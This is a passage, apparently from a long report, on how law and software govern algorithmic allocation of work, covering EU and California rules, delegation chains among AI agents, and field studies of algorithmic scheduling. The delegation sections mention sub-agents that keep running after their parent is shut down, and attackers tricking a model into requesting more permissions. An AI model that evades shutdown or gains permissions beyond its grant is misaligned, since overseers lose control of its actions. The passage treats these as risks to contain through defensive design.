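The directive's definition of an automated decision-making system includes software that only supports a decision. It expressly covers access to work assignments, their organisation and working time, so it applies to software that assigns deliveries. Platforms must disclose the main parameters of such a system and their relative importance. If a platform used penalty weights like Suita's, its workers could find out roughly how much weight the system gave their Saturdays.

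Article 10 requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee these systems. The overseers must have the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. This protection matters for a manager who worries that every override will raise her wage bill.

A human being must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate someone's contract or account, or "any other decision of equivalent detriment". The power to override an automated decision is not enough in these cases. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this rule has no exception for consent or contractual necessity.

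Under Article 11, people can get an explanation of any decision that a system took or supported, and can discuss it with a contact person. For the most serious decisions, the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If someone asks for a review, the platform must answer within two weeks. If the decision infringed the person's rights, the platform must correct it, or pay compensation if it can't. Since these rights cover decisions that software merely supported, a platform cannot avoid them by adding a token reviewer. The Article 11 rights do not apply to self-employed people whom EU law classes as business users.

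A directive takes full effect only once national governments write it into their own law, and the deadline for doing so was 2 December 2026. In late November, Human Rights Watch's *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections* reported that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had finished, while eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft. Lithuania became the fourth to finish by the deadline, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). About ten other countries had closed consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive.

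Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) reports that Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute is not especially alarmed by the delay in implementing the directive, particularly in countries with elections. She is more worried that the Czech government will use the directive to weaken labour law elsewhere. The European Commission can take late governments to court and seek fines, but this is slow. Until Germany implements the directive, a courier there generally cannot sue a private platform for breaking Article 10.

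### High-risk software in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers ordinary employers as well as platforms. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI systems intended to allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics. This seems to include schedulers that profile workers' skills and preferences from their replies, as Maritan's StaffPro does, but it may not include those that use only workers' availability.

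The act does not require a person to decide dismissals or rosters. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can understand the systems' limits and disregard, override or reverse their output. Employers must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority, and must tell workers about the system before using it. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

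### California's human in the loop

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's No Robo Bosses Act on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) bars employers from relying solely on an automated decision system when deciding whether to discipline or fire an employee. An employer that relies "primarily" on such a system must have a person corroborate the decision, and must disregard the system's output if that person finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that software was the main basis for the decision and that a person corroborated it.

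The act does not define "disciplinary" or "termination". National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* points out that it doesn't define "primarily relies" either. The act gives employees no standalone right to sue, and each violation carries a $500 civil penalty.

In June the bill still required the reviewer to conduct an independent investigation, but the final act lets the reviewer corroborate the decision from the same data that the system used. Suppose an attendance tool recommends dismissing a worker for three missed shifts. A personnel officer opens the attendance file, finds the three missed shifts and confirms the recommendation. The worker was in hospital, but the file doesn't record that. The officer has arguably complied with the act, but like Uber's reviewers, she has added little to the decision.

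The act does not cover rosters unless they amount to discipline. An earlier bill, SB 7, would have required employers to give notice before using software for employment-related decisions. Duane Morris' *Robo Boss Rejection* (2025) quotes the bill's definition of these decisions, which included work hours, schedules and the assignment of work. But SB 7 required human review only for discipline and dismissal, and Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. The 2026 bill became narrower as it was amended. Its successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) replace "worker" with "employee" and drop most references to "deactivation", the platforms' word for closing an account, so it does not cover self-employed drivers.

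### Ending a job one shift at a time

These laws mostly leave dismissal to people and let supervised software allocate work. This distinction is practical because a dismissal happens on a specific date, someone can give reasons for it, and a court can review it, while rosters change constantly and most changes do little harm.

For workers without guaranteed hours, however, the roster can have the same effect as a dismissal. Suppose a worker normally gets 30 hours a week at £13 an hour, and a system that rates her slightly below her colleagues cuts her hours by 10% each week. She loses three hours in the first week, which might be a quiet spell. After ten weeks she works about ten and a half hours, and her weekly pay has fallen from £390 to about £136. She will probably leave, and the firm's records will show that she resigned, even though at no point was there a dismissal decision for a person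 to make.

A court in Bologna ruled on a milder version of this on 31 December 2020. Deliveroo's riders in Italy booked their shifts through an app that opened the following week's slots on Mondays at 11:00, 15:00 and 17:00. Riders with the best scores could book at 11:00, and those who had to wait until 17:00 chose from what was left. The scores measured reliability and participation in the busy evening hours from Friday to Sunday. A rider's reliability score fell if she missed a booked session or cancelled it less than 24 hours ahead. Three branches of the CGIL trade union confederation sued, arguing that a rider who joined a strike lost her place in the ranking just like one who missed a session without a good reason.

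The tribunal agreed and found indirect discrimination, meaning that an apparently neutral rule put a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The system penalised riders for absences regardless of the reason, including striking, and the tribunal observed that it would treat illness or caring for a child in the same way. Deliveroo already made exceptions for some accidents at work and for faults in its own app, so it could have allowed for other reasons. The tribunal ordered it to pay €50,000 and publish the ruling. Deliveroo had stopped using the booking system shortly before.

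The tribunal treated a low place in the queue as a restriction on access to work, even though Deliveroo had not dismissed these riders. The decision is good evidence that the law can take allocation as seriously as dismissal, but weaker evidence that a person must do the allocating, because the fault lay in the rule. A human dispatcher who applied the same rule would also have discriminated. Deliveroo could have met the tribunal's objection by letting riders record a reason for their absence, with no human decision at any stage.

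The directive's phrase "equivalent detriment" could cover the worker whose hours shrink, if a court is willing to treat ten weekly rosters together as a single decision. Her best argument may be that the platform "restricted" her account, even though it never blocked it. Under the California act, she would have to show that the cuts were disciplinary. She could plausibly do so if the system reduces hours as a penalty for lateness, but it would be difficult if the system only predicts that someone else will pack faster.

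Lawmakers could instead base the rule on a decision's effect, requiring a person to decide before any roster takes a worker below half her usual hours, as Caputo would have a person sign off on large shifts. In the example, that would stop the decline in the seventh week, when she is due about 14 hours. The baseline would have to stay fixed for some months, or a slow enough decline would lower it too. Firms could still cut her hours to 51% without a person deciding, but she would keep half her income, and the manager would at least have to look at the pattern if the system went further. The third Saturday would need its own trigger, because it doesn't change the worker's hours.

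### What a human decision costs

Employers object that human review uses up the savings they bought the software to get. Crowell & Moring tells clients in *California SB 947 No Robo Bosses Act* that the requirement arguably limits any efficiencies. Elletson (2025) reports in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* that Newsom objected to SB 7 because it imposed notice requirements on businesses "using even the most innocuous tools".

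Critics of mandatory human review are plainly right about a rule covering every assignment. At ten minutes each, checking all of the warehouse's 400 weekly assignments would take 67 hours and cost £1,600 at £24 an hour, so the firm would gain little over writing rosters by hand. Workers would also object if nobody could replace a sick colleague at five on Saturday until a manager rang back.

Reserving only a short list of decisions for a person costs far less. If the warehouse dismisses ten people a year and a manager spends two hours on each case, the work takes 20 hours a year and costs the firm £480. Examining six third-Saturday cases a week takes an hour.

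One reason to make the requirement law is that a firm counting only its own costs and savings will skip some checks that are worth making. In the earlier example, a check cost the firm £4 and saved it £3 on average. If the one assignment in ten that is bad also costs the worker the equivalent of £20, the check prevents £5 of harm on average and is worth making. The firm still won't make it voluntarily, because £2 of that benefit goes to the worker.

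Speed is a more serious difficulty for platforms. If a thief has taken over a driver's account, the company will want to block it within seconds, but the directive requires a person to make even a decision to suspend it. A platform can ask the driver to log in again while somebody reviews the case, and a large platform can afford night staff, though it will be tempted to hire too few. A reviewer with 300 flagged accounts in an eight-hour shift has 96 seconds for each, which is enough time to read the system's reason and approve it but leaves little time to check it.

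## How authority passes along chains of people and machine agents

Instead of producing the whole roster itself, the warehouse's allocation system could leave night-shift overtime to one sub-agent (a software agent that works for another agent) and robot maintenance to a second. Either sub-agent could then assign work to people. Those who disagree about whether the system has authority also disagree about what it can pass on. Lawyers had a rule for chains of human delegates long before scheduling software existed.

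### A delegate may not delegate

Someone who holds a delegated power may not delegate it again without permission, a rule often quoted in Latin as *delegatus non potest delegare*. A principal usually picks a delegate for her judgement, and loses the benefit of that judgement if the delegate gives the job to somebody else. Justia's *California Civil Code Sections 2349-2351* (2005) lists four exceptions. Unless the principal forbids it, an agent can pass on her powers when the act is "purely mechanical", when she cannot lawfully do it herself but a sub-agent can, when local custom allows it, or when the principal has specially authorised it. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 2349* shows that the same exceptions were still in force in December 2025.

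The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (1918) applied the rule to a woman who sought a commission from a property owner she had never met. She said the owner's agent, Knott, had engaged her to help with a sale. The court accepted that Knott might have employed her to assist him, but found that he had no authority to engage her on the owner's behalf. Under California's code, too, a sub-agent hired without authority works for the agent who hired her, and the original principal has no connection with her.

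Suppose a firm has asked a duty manager to write the roster, and she wants software to do it. Filling in a fixed rotation is mechanical, so she probably needs no permission. Deciding who has worked too many Saturdays is not mechanical, so she would need either the firm's express consent or a custom that allows it. Such a custom may develop as more warehouses buy this software. Justia's *CA Prob Code § 4205* (2022) similarly lets Californians who hold a power of attorney delegate mechanical acts. They can revoke the delegation, and they remain responsible to the person who appointed them.

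The American Law Institute's Restatement holds that computer programs cannot be legal agents. If so, the legal rule on delegation by agents does not govern what one program hands to another, but engineers have designed similar rules. In *AgentCap* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, an agent can delegate only if a rule explicitly allows its type to delegate to the recipient's type. The rule also limits how many times the recipients can delegate in turn. Tomašev and colleagues propose "meta-permissions", which limit the permissions an agent may grant to others. They reason, much as lawyers do, that an agent may be able to do a task without being a good judge of who else can do it.

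### Google DeepMind's framework, step by step

Meta-permissions are a small part of *Intelligent AI Delegation*, the framework that Tomašev and colleagues published in February 2026. The framework covers people who delegate to AI systems, and AI systems that delegate to each other or to people. For example, the warehouse manager might tell the allocation system to cover a busy week with overtime and to share the overtime fairly.

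The system begins by breaking the job into parts. Under what Tomašev and colleagues call contract-first decomposition, it may delegate a part only if somebody can verify the result precisely. If a part is too subjective or takes too much effort to verify, the system splits it again. For example, it would have to split "share the overtime fairly" into rules such as "give nobody more than eight hours." The system also marks the parts that need a person. This procedure has a weakness for allocating work, because the parts that are easy to check may not add up to the original aim. A schedule can keep everyone within the eight-hour limit and still give all the overtime to the people who find it hardest to refuse.

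Next, the delegator looks for someone to do each part. A central register could list every agent and worker with their skills and availability, but Tomašev and colleagues doubt that this would scale, and prefer markets in which people and agents bid for tasks. The delegator checks the bidders' certificates, negotiates terms and signs a contract. To protect both sides, the contract must include compensation if the delegator cancels the task and a right to renegotiate if circumstances change. A firm with 40 workers has little need for a market to find a night crew. Tomašev and colleagues accept that short, routine tasks should skip the procedure, since negotiating and checking could cost more than the task is worth. Most shift assignments surely belong in that category.

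The delegate then needs permissions, which it can hold indefinitely for routine work that is easy to undo. For high-stakes work, it should get them only for the length of the task, with a person's approval where appropriate. If it delegates part of the job, it may pass on only the permissions that part requires. When an agent's reputation drops suddenly or its behaviour looks suspicious, the framework cancels active permissions along the whole chain.

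Monitoring is harder in a chain because the original delegator often can't see past the next link. If the allocation system hires a vendor's agent, which hires another, the vendor's agent has to monitor its own delegate and send the allocation system a signed report on the work. The signature proves who wrote the report, but not that the report is true. The allocation system then checks how well the vendor's agent monitors, perhaps by relying on a certificate from an outside body.

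Someone must verify the result before anyone closes the task. The delegator can inspect it directly or pay an auditor to do so. Several agents can also judge it independently, with a reward for those who agree with the majority, or the delegate can supply a cryptographic proof that it ran a particular program correctly. Direct inspection is enough to confirm that six people are on the Saturday list. A cryptographic proof could show that the optimiser ran exactly as designed, but that would not reassure a worker who objects to the design.

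Liability follows the contracts, so in a chain of three agents, if the last one's mistake costs the first one money, the first claims from the second and the second from the last. For long chains, Tomašev and colleagues suggest "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for fresh authority. Since software owns nothing, a company would have to cover any liability an agent accepted, or somebody would have to deposit money in advance. Under their framework, delegates put up such a deposit.

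Tomašev and colleagues also want AI systems to give people some work that machines could do. If software handles every routine case, people step in only when something unusual goes wrong, and by then they may have lost the practice that would help them fix it. They would accept some inefficiency to keep people's skills up. Under their framework, junior staff would get tasks slightly beyond their current ability, with less help from the AI as they improve. The Decoder's *Deepmind suggests AI should occasionally assign humans busywork* makes this sound more pointless than it is. By the estimates from Suita, building two rosters a year by hand would take the water utility about 25 extra hours, but somebody there would still know how to do it. The case is weaker when the person doing the slower work doesn't need the skill, and a worker could fairly ask whether she needs it.

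This framework is a proposal, and Tomašev and colleagues report no experiments. They found that none of the existing protocols they examined did everything it requires. The Model Context Protocol, which connects AI models to tools and data, can grant or withhold the use of a tool but has no built-in way to allow only some of its operations. Agent2Agent, which lets agents exchange tasks, treats a task as complete when the delegate marks it complete. Engineers have made more progress on limiting permissions, partly because a program can check those limits without judging anyone's work.

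### Thirty hours out of a hundred

Authority containment is the principle that no link in a chain may pass on more than it received. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* uses the term, and other writers call the narrowing at each link attenuation. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) states it for a chain of software components s₁ → s₂ → … → sₖ as

Cap(sₖ) ⊆ Cap(sₖ₋₁) ⊆ … ⊆ Cap(s₁),

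where Cap(s) is the set of things that s may do and ⊆ means "contains nothing outside". If every link obeys the rule towards the next one, the last link cannot have a power that the first one lacked.

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) adds prohibitions and budgets. At each step, the new delegate may do only what both its delegator's permissions and its own role allow, and it inherits every prohibition placed on anyone before it in the chain. If the allocation system may roster day staff and night staff, and a sub-agent's role covers night staff and agency staff, the sub-agent may roster only night staff. Software outside the language model computes these limits, so an attacker who tricks the model into asking for more permissions still doesn't get them.

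Suppose on Monday the manager grants the allocation system 100 hours of overtime to assign by 6 p.m. on Friday. The system grants 30 of those hours to the night-shift sub-agent, with the same deadline. On Tuesday the sub-agent tries to assign 40 hours. The software refuses the request because it exceeds the sub-agent's grant, even though the manager's grant would cover it. The other 70 hours still belong to the allocation system, and the sub-agent would have to ask it for ten of them. If the sub-agent instead tried to grant 40 hours to a helper of its own, *AgentCap* would reject the request as malformed, without considering its merits.

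The software has to keep a running total of assigned hours. If it checked each request separately, the sub-agent could assign 20 hours on Tuesday and 20 more on Wednesday, because each request is below the 30-hour limit. With a running total, only ten hours would remain after Tuesday, so Wednesday's request would be blocked. Muruaga requires each delegate to count the hours already used by those above it in the chain, because otherwise the limit would reset with every handover.

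Keeping each grant within the one above it does not limit the total granted across branches. The allocation system, which received 100 hours, could grant 30 to each of four sub-agents, for a total of 120. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol, for human delegates as well as AI agents, that reserves capacity against a total before it lets anyone act. After three grants of 30, ten hours would remain and the fourth grant would fail. The protocol makes each reservation in one indivisible step, so two sub-agents that ask at the same instant cannot both get the last ten hours.

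Muruaga tested an implementation in 99 scenarios with delegation chains two to eight links long. Such tests can show that the limits hold in software, but none of the scenarios involved a workforce, so they don't show whether a business could write limits that suit its staff. Even the deadline in this example is ambiguous. If the sub-agent assigns a Saturday shift at 5:55 on Friday, it has met the deadline only if the deadline applies to when overtime is assigned rather than when it is worked. The manager may not have thought about which she meant.

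### Signed, expiring and revocable credentials

The simplest way to let an agent assign overtime is to give it the manager's password, but the firm's records will then show that the manager made every assignment. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this impersonation. It recommends that the agent instead use an access token, a short digital document that a program presents to prove what it may do, and that the token name both the person who delegated and the agent that acted. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), the user signs a delegation token that can state the agent's goal and limits, when the permission expires, and where other systems can check whether the user has revoked it.

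One such token covers the step from the manager to the allocation system. The step to the sub-agent is harder. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that OAuth 2.0, the usual standard for letting one program use another on someone's behalf, assumes that a person consents on the spot and that there is only one step of delegation. Many designers use macaroons, which are tokens that any holder can restrict further but whose restrictions nobody can remove. Tomašev and colleagues propose basing their "Delegation Capability Tokens" on macaroons or a similar format. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a restriction works only if the system that checks it can interpret it. For example, a payroll server can't enforce "night staff only" if it has no list of night staff.

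In the overtime example, the manager signs a token for 100 hours and the allocation system signs a narrower one for 30. When the sub-agent assigns a shift, the staff app can check the chain as *AgentCap* does, working back from the sub-agent's token. At each step it checks the signature, whether the grant stays within the limits of the one above it, and whether anyone has revoked it. It repeats these checks for every assignment, so if half the lorries cancel on Wednesday and the manager revokes her grant, the next assignment fails even though nobody has revoked the sub-agent's own token.

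Real firms will have webs of grants as well as chains. The day manager and the night manager might both give hours to the same sub-agent. These grants form a delegation graph, with a point for each party and an arrow for each grant. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a method that revokes one grant and lets the agent continue as long as an independent route to it remains. The sub-agent could then keep assigning the night manager's hours after the day manager withdrew hers. A firm may also want to pause an agent without cancelling its grant. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) separates the limit of an agent's authority from the portion it can currently use, so the firm could freeze the sub-agent's 30 hours for a morning while somebody investigates strange clock-in data.

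Switching a system off is separate from revoking its mandate. According to *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, different parties can hold these two powers, for instance when a vendor runs the agent and a customer holds the mandate. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that sub-agents can keep running after the agent that launched them is shut down. A warehouse that drops its scheduling vendor should therefore revoke the overtime grants and confirm that the vendor has stopped every sub-agent. Otherwise, workers may keep receiving shifts from sub-agents that nobody knows are running.

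These designs are new. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes preserving the chain and narrowing it at each step as an intuition shared by a few early sources, not yet a settled consensus. *AI Identity* reports that a project at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has identified the lack of a standard format for delegation chains as an obstacle to adoption. Until there is one, a firm with agents from two vendors may be unable to check a chain that runs through both.

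### A valid chain and a bad shift

Even a perfect chain of delegation proves only what the firm's computers allowed. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that current protocols can establish that an agent had technical authorisation, but not who is legally responsible for it, under what legal authority it acted, or whether anyone validly granted that authority. If the firm's rules let the manager approve up to 60 hours a week and she signs for 100, her signature is genuine and every later check succeeds, but she had no right to approve the extra 40.

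The firm can fix that by adding a link above her with a limit of 60. A link for the employment contract, which matters most to the staff, would be harder to add. In Simon's model, a firm's authority extends only as far as its workers agreed. If their contracts make overtime voluntary, the manager can neither require it nor delegate the power to require it, even if her token allows it. Under this model, containment should start with the employment contract, but in *AgentCap* the chain goes back only to a key held by the software that applies the firm's policies.

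The chain also doesn't show whether an assignment was fair. The sub-agent could split its 30 overtime hours among three people who have slept badly for two weeks and still pass every check. Muruaga says that the model limits what an agent may do but does not establish that a permitted act is the right one. The firm can turn some of its ideas about fairness into limits, such as a maximum of five overtime hours per person, which would require the sub-agent to use at least six people. But someone has to think of each limit beforehand, and nobody is likely to have written one about sleep.

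A firm might instead appoint a second agent to look for unfair shifts. Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, discuss a similar arrangement in research, where a "critic" agent may find a problem but lack the authority to stop the work. A fairness checker that can flag a third Saturday shift but can't hold back the roster would have the same defect. Zheng and colleagues also think a person's approval is meaningful only if she can inspect the evidence, ask for further checks and actually overrule the recommendation. A manager's digital signature on an overtime plan doesn't show how long she spent reviewing it.

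### When the last link is a person

A chain of delegation only has to give a machine agent permission to act. If a robot is able and permitted to enter the cold store, the system can send it there. But permission alone does not oblige a worker to act. An authorization token makes the payroll system accept her overtime hours, but she has a duty to work them only if the assignment is a legitimate directive, which means at least that it falls within what she agreed to when she took the job.

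People who believe that an allocation system can hold authority can treat the tokens as a chain of command, so that the sub-agent's assignments bind the night staff up to 30 hours. On the instrument view, the chain is only a record of how the firm arrived at its own order. On the intermediate view, the manager passed on discretion over 100 hours and the system passed on discretion over 30, but each worker's duty was still to the firm. People who hold any of these views can agree that an assignment beyond the grant creates no duty by itself.

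That helps workers less than it seems to. Suppose a fault lets the sub-agent assign 40 hours, ten to each of four people, when its grant covers only 30. The total doesn't show whose hours are outside the grant. All four people receive the same ordinary message, and none of them can be expected to audit the tokens. It would be sensible for the firm to pay anyone who worked, since its app told them to, and to let any of the four refuse the hours.

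Containment also makes it harder for the worker to get help from whatever assigned her the shift. Each link has less power than the one above it, so the sub-agent that messages her has the least. It may be able to swap her with someone else on nights, but it cannot borrow someone from the day team, and it cannot delay the lorries if every night worker has a good reason to stay at home. Her appeal has to go past both pieces of software to the manager. The credentials can at least show her whom to ask. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, propose an identity scheme that ties each agent's actions to a responsible person through a time-limited authorisation. The time limit should apply only to giving out work. If the manager's power to change the overtime also ended on Friday evening, a worker who complained on Saturday morning would have nobody who could help her.

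Long chains make such appeals more important. Tomašev and colleagues worry that agents will pass along any instruction that breaks no explicit rule, so that a small misunderstanding near the top affects every step below it. They want agents to stop and ask when an instruction seems wrong in context. In a warehouse, the worker with the sick child may be the first in the chain to know that the instruction is wrong.

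Revoking authority affects people differently from software agents. If the manager cancels the overtime at 5:55 p.m. on Friday, the agents stop and lose nothing, but the worker may already have paid a babysitter for Saturday night. Revocation prevents new assignments but does not reimburse her. For that, she needs something like the cancellation payment that Tomašev and colleagues propose writing into the contract before the work begins.

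## Whether people accept allocation by machines, and whether override works

Two of the arguments about allocation systems depend on how people behave. Under Barnard's theory, an order has authority only if the person who receives it accepts it. The view that a system has discretion without authority assumes that managers can overrule it and sometimes do. Researchers have studied both acceptance and overruling in laboratories, shops and warehouses. Most used software that could not hold a conversation, so their results describe the systems of that time.

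### A robot that hands out the work

In *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015) tested how much say people want over the division of work when one of their teammates is a robot. They recruited 24 volunteers around a university campus. Each volunteer assembled a Lego model with an experimenter who acted as an assistant and a robot that could only fetch parts.

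Each volunteer did the job three times, once under each of three conditions, in an order that varied between volunteers. In one, the volunteer assigned every task. In another, the volunteer chose only their own tasks, and the robot divided the rest between itself and the assistant. In the third, the robot assigned every task. The robot always decided the sequence of the tasks, so the conditions differed only in who assigned them.

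| Who assigned the tasks | Planning time (seconds) | Assembly time (seconds) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer | 315 | 582 | 897 |
| Volunteer and robot | 108 | 564 | 672 |
| Robot | 30 | 520 | 550 |

Most of the 347 seconds the robot saved came from planning. The volunteers planned on paper and had no chance to practise, so an experienced supervisor would probably close much of that gap. The robot's assignments also shortened the assembly itself by 62 seconds, or about 11%.

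The volunteers in Gombolay and colleagues' study were most willing to work with the robot again if it assigned all the tasks, and least willing if they had to assign everything themselves. The researchers had expected people to like sharing the decision best. One volunteer said that planning for three workers had been a headache, but another found "something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers". A few wanted the robot to assign the work but let people override it when they got bored or overwhelmed.

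In a second experiment, a person took the robot's place and pretended to draw up the schedule with pen and paper, while an experimenter ran the same algorithm. Volunteers reported more trust and respect for this colleague than the first group had for the robot. But the power to assign work improved people's opinion of the robot more than their opinion of the person. Gombolay and colleagues had predicted this, because people expect less of robots. Some of the enthusiasm for the robot's scheduling may therefore have been surprise, which would fade with daily use.

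Gombolay and colleagues acknowledge that their volunteers were students and young professionals with no reason to fear losing their jobs to a robot, and that each spent only 90 minutes in the experiment. The volunteers also wanted the fast schedule that the algorithm was designed to produce, because the experimenters had asked them to finish quickly. People in that position will readily hand over the planning. A worker scheduled for her third Saturday night in a row wants a night off, which a faster schedule doesn't give her.

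### The same pick lists from a machine and from a person

For *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*, Bai, Dai and colleagues (2022) ran a 15-day experiment with warehouse workers at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, whose job was to collect products by following pick lists. Half the workers, chosen at random, received their lists from a machine that appeared to use an algorithm, and the other half received theirs from a person. The same rule decided who got which list in both groups. After receiving their lists, everyone worked as usual from lists on their devices, according to Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms*.

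Bai and colleagues found that workers who received their tasks from a machine rated the process as fairer, by about one standard deviation, and were between 15.56% and 17.86% more efficient. The difference lasted beyond the first day and appeared again in a separate group of warehouse workers. In their online experiments, people in the United States also considered algorithmic assignment fairer.

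Bai attributes the extra output to workers' sense of fairness. This is plausible, because a person who hands out lists might save the easy ones for friends, and workers can suspect favoritism even when there is none. But the random assignment shows only that the machine raised both perceived fairness and output, not that one caused the other. Workers may also have picked faster because they thought a machine was more likely to notice if they slowed down.

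Both groups' lists came from the same rule, so the machine's lists were no fairer. UCLA Anderson Review quotes the team's description of a process "seemingly driven by an algorithm". A firm could presumably get some of the same benefit by attributing a manager's roster to an algorithm, or by using a real algorithm that gives the night shifts to whoever complains least, at least until the workers compared their shifts.

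This is a problem for anyone who wants to base a system's authority on acceptance. In Barnard's theory, the belief is enough, so the machine's lists had at least as much authority as the person's. But if acceptance is supposed to show that workers have agreed to something, it matters that they could have been wrong about what they were accepting. The experiment also did not test whether workers felt bound by the machine. Both groups had to collect what was on their lists, and picking faster is a sign of effort or goodwill, not of a sense of duty.

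### Being told what to do and being judged

Telling workers that a machine is involved can also make them less productive. In *Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback*, Tong, Jia and colleagues (2021) ran a field experiment in a company that used AI to track employees' behaviour, evaluate their performance and recommend improvements. They separated the effect of using the AI from the effect of telling employees about it. The AI's analysis improved the feedback, which raised productivity, but productivity fell among employees who learned that the feedback came from AI. At Alibaba, by contrast, workers were more productive when an algorithm appeared to be involved.

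One of the two companies used its machines to give workers pick lists, and the other used them to give feedback on performance. A worker can follow a list of items to fetch without taking it personally, but she may think that only somebody who understands the job should judge how well she does it.

Lee (2018), in *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions*, found a similar division in an online experiment about four managerial decisions. Some participants read that a manager had made the decision, and others that an algorithm had. Participants considered the algorithm as fair and trustworthy as the manager for assigning and scheduling work, which seemed to require mechanical skills. Hiring and evaluating people seemed to require human skills. For those decisions, participants considered the algorithm less fair and less trustworthy than the manager, and its decisions made them feel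 worse.

Lee also asked people to explain their ratings. When they rated the manager and the algorithm as equally fair, they attributed the manager's fairness to her authority and the algorithm's to its efficiency and objectivity. This suggests that people may follow an algorithm's schedule because they think it is probably right, which in Raz's terms would mean treating it as an expert rather than a practical authority.

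Lee's participants were responding to a fictional scenario, so the decisions did not affect their own schedules. Lee also counts scheduling as mechanical, but assigning someone a third Saturday shift may not fit that category, because deciding whether a worker has already done her share of weekends is partly a judgement about her.

Wikipedia's volunteer editors had a chance to contest a machine's judgements of their work. A study published in *MIS Quarterly* in January 2026, summarised in University of Colorado Boulder's *The rise of the bot boss*, examines the site's introduction in 2010 of ClueBot, a program to remove vandalism. At the time, ClueBot caught about 70% of the edits that people had identified as vandalism, but it also overruled some contributors whose edits were legitimate. The researchers, who include Likoebe Maruping, co-author of the delegation theory discussed earlier,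 analysed weeks of public debate among editors, developers and Wikipedia's leaders over whether to approve the bot.

Contributors could not change ClueBot, but they could complain to the committee that decided what it was allowed to do, and the committee could raise the complaints with the developers. The developers refined its rules, limited its authority and added formal ways to challenge its decisions. Its error rate fell. Jason Thatcher, one of the researchers, calls the process a negotiation and thinks employers should allow something similar.

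But ClueBot did not assign work, and the people who argued about it were volunteers, who could complain in public or stop editing without risking their pay. The study also follows a single case, with no comparison group, and people who join a debate about a bot probably care more than most. It does show that acceptance can depend on more than how a system appears, since the contributors knew what the program did and got some of it changed. This is similar to the earlier suggestion that a union could negotiate the mandate of an allocation system.

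Workers might find it easier to complain to a machine. The preprint *Voice to algorithmic leader instead of human leaders* examines whether employees' sense of fairness and psychological safety explains their readiness to speak up to an algorithmic leader, and presents such leaders as having positive effects on subordinates. A worker who would never tell her supervisor that weekend shifts are assigned unfairly might well type it into an app. Whether this helps her depends on who reads the message and what they can change.

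### When it pays to change the software's answer

Managers who override a schedule also reject a machine's decision, but they have the right to do so. Kwon, Raman and Tamayo (2022), in *Human-Computer Interactions in Demand Forecasting and Labor Scheduling Decisions*, studied shops where an AI tool forecasts demand and schedules staff. They examined how managers can raise workforce productivity by overriding the tool, so they did not treat every override as a failure to follow the data.

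An override might help by keeping people's schedules consistent. Elsewhere in Kwon (2024), *Essays on Labor Productivity in Retail Stores*, Kwon and Raman argue that inconsistent schedules can make people more likely to be late or absent, even though such schedules may match staffing to demand more closely. Suppose that 10% of people miss unfamiliar shifts and 2% miss their usual ones. If 50 people are given unfamiliar shifts, five will be absent, compared with one if they all keep their usual hours. A manager who restores the usual hours departs from the forecast but may still have more people on the shop floor when customers arrive.

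Such research must account for the fact that managers choose when to override. Their overrides will look worse than they are if managers make them mostly in weeks when something has already gone wrong, and better than they are if the best managers override most. Productivity is also the shop's measure of success, and a change that raises it may not suit the people on the roster.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, studied workers at Alibaba's packing stations whose software told them which box to use for an order and how to pack the items. The workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, and on average the departures made packing slower. Some workers had information that the algorithm lacked. For example, someone holding a coat can see that it will fold into a smaller box. Others found the instructions too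 fiddly to carry out, or didn't want to try, and took a larger box.

Sun and colleagues trained a model to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance rather than forbidding workers to depart from them. They randomly assigned orders to the old algorithm or the new one. Among the targeted packages, workers moved 23.8% to a larger box under the new algorithm, compared with 29.5% under the old one, and average packing time was 4.5% lower. Olin Blog reports that the new algorithm could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year. The mistakes wasted only seconds and cardboard, and packers could see the result at once. The harm from a bad roster may take months to appear as sickness and resignations, so the experiment provides little evidence about rostering.

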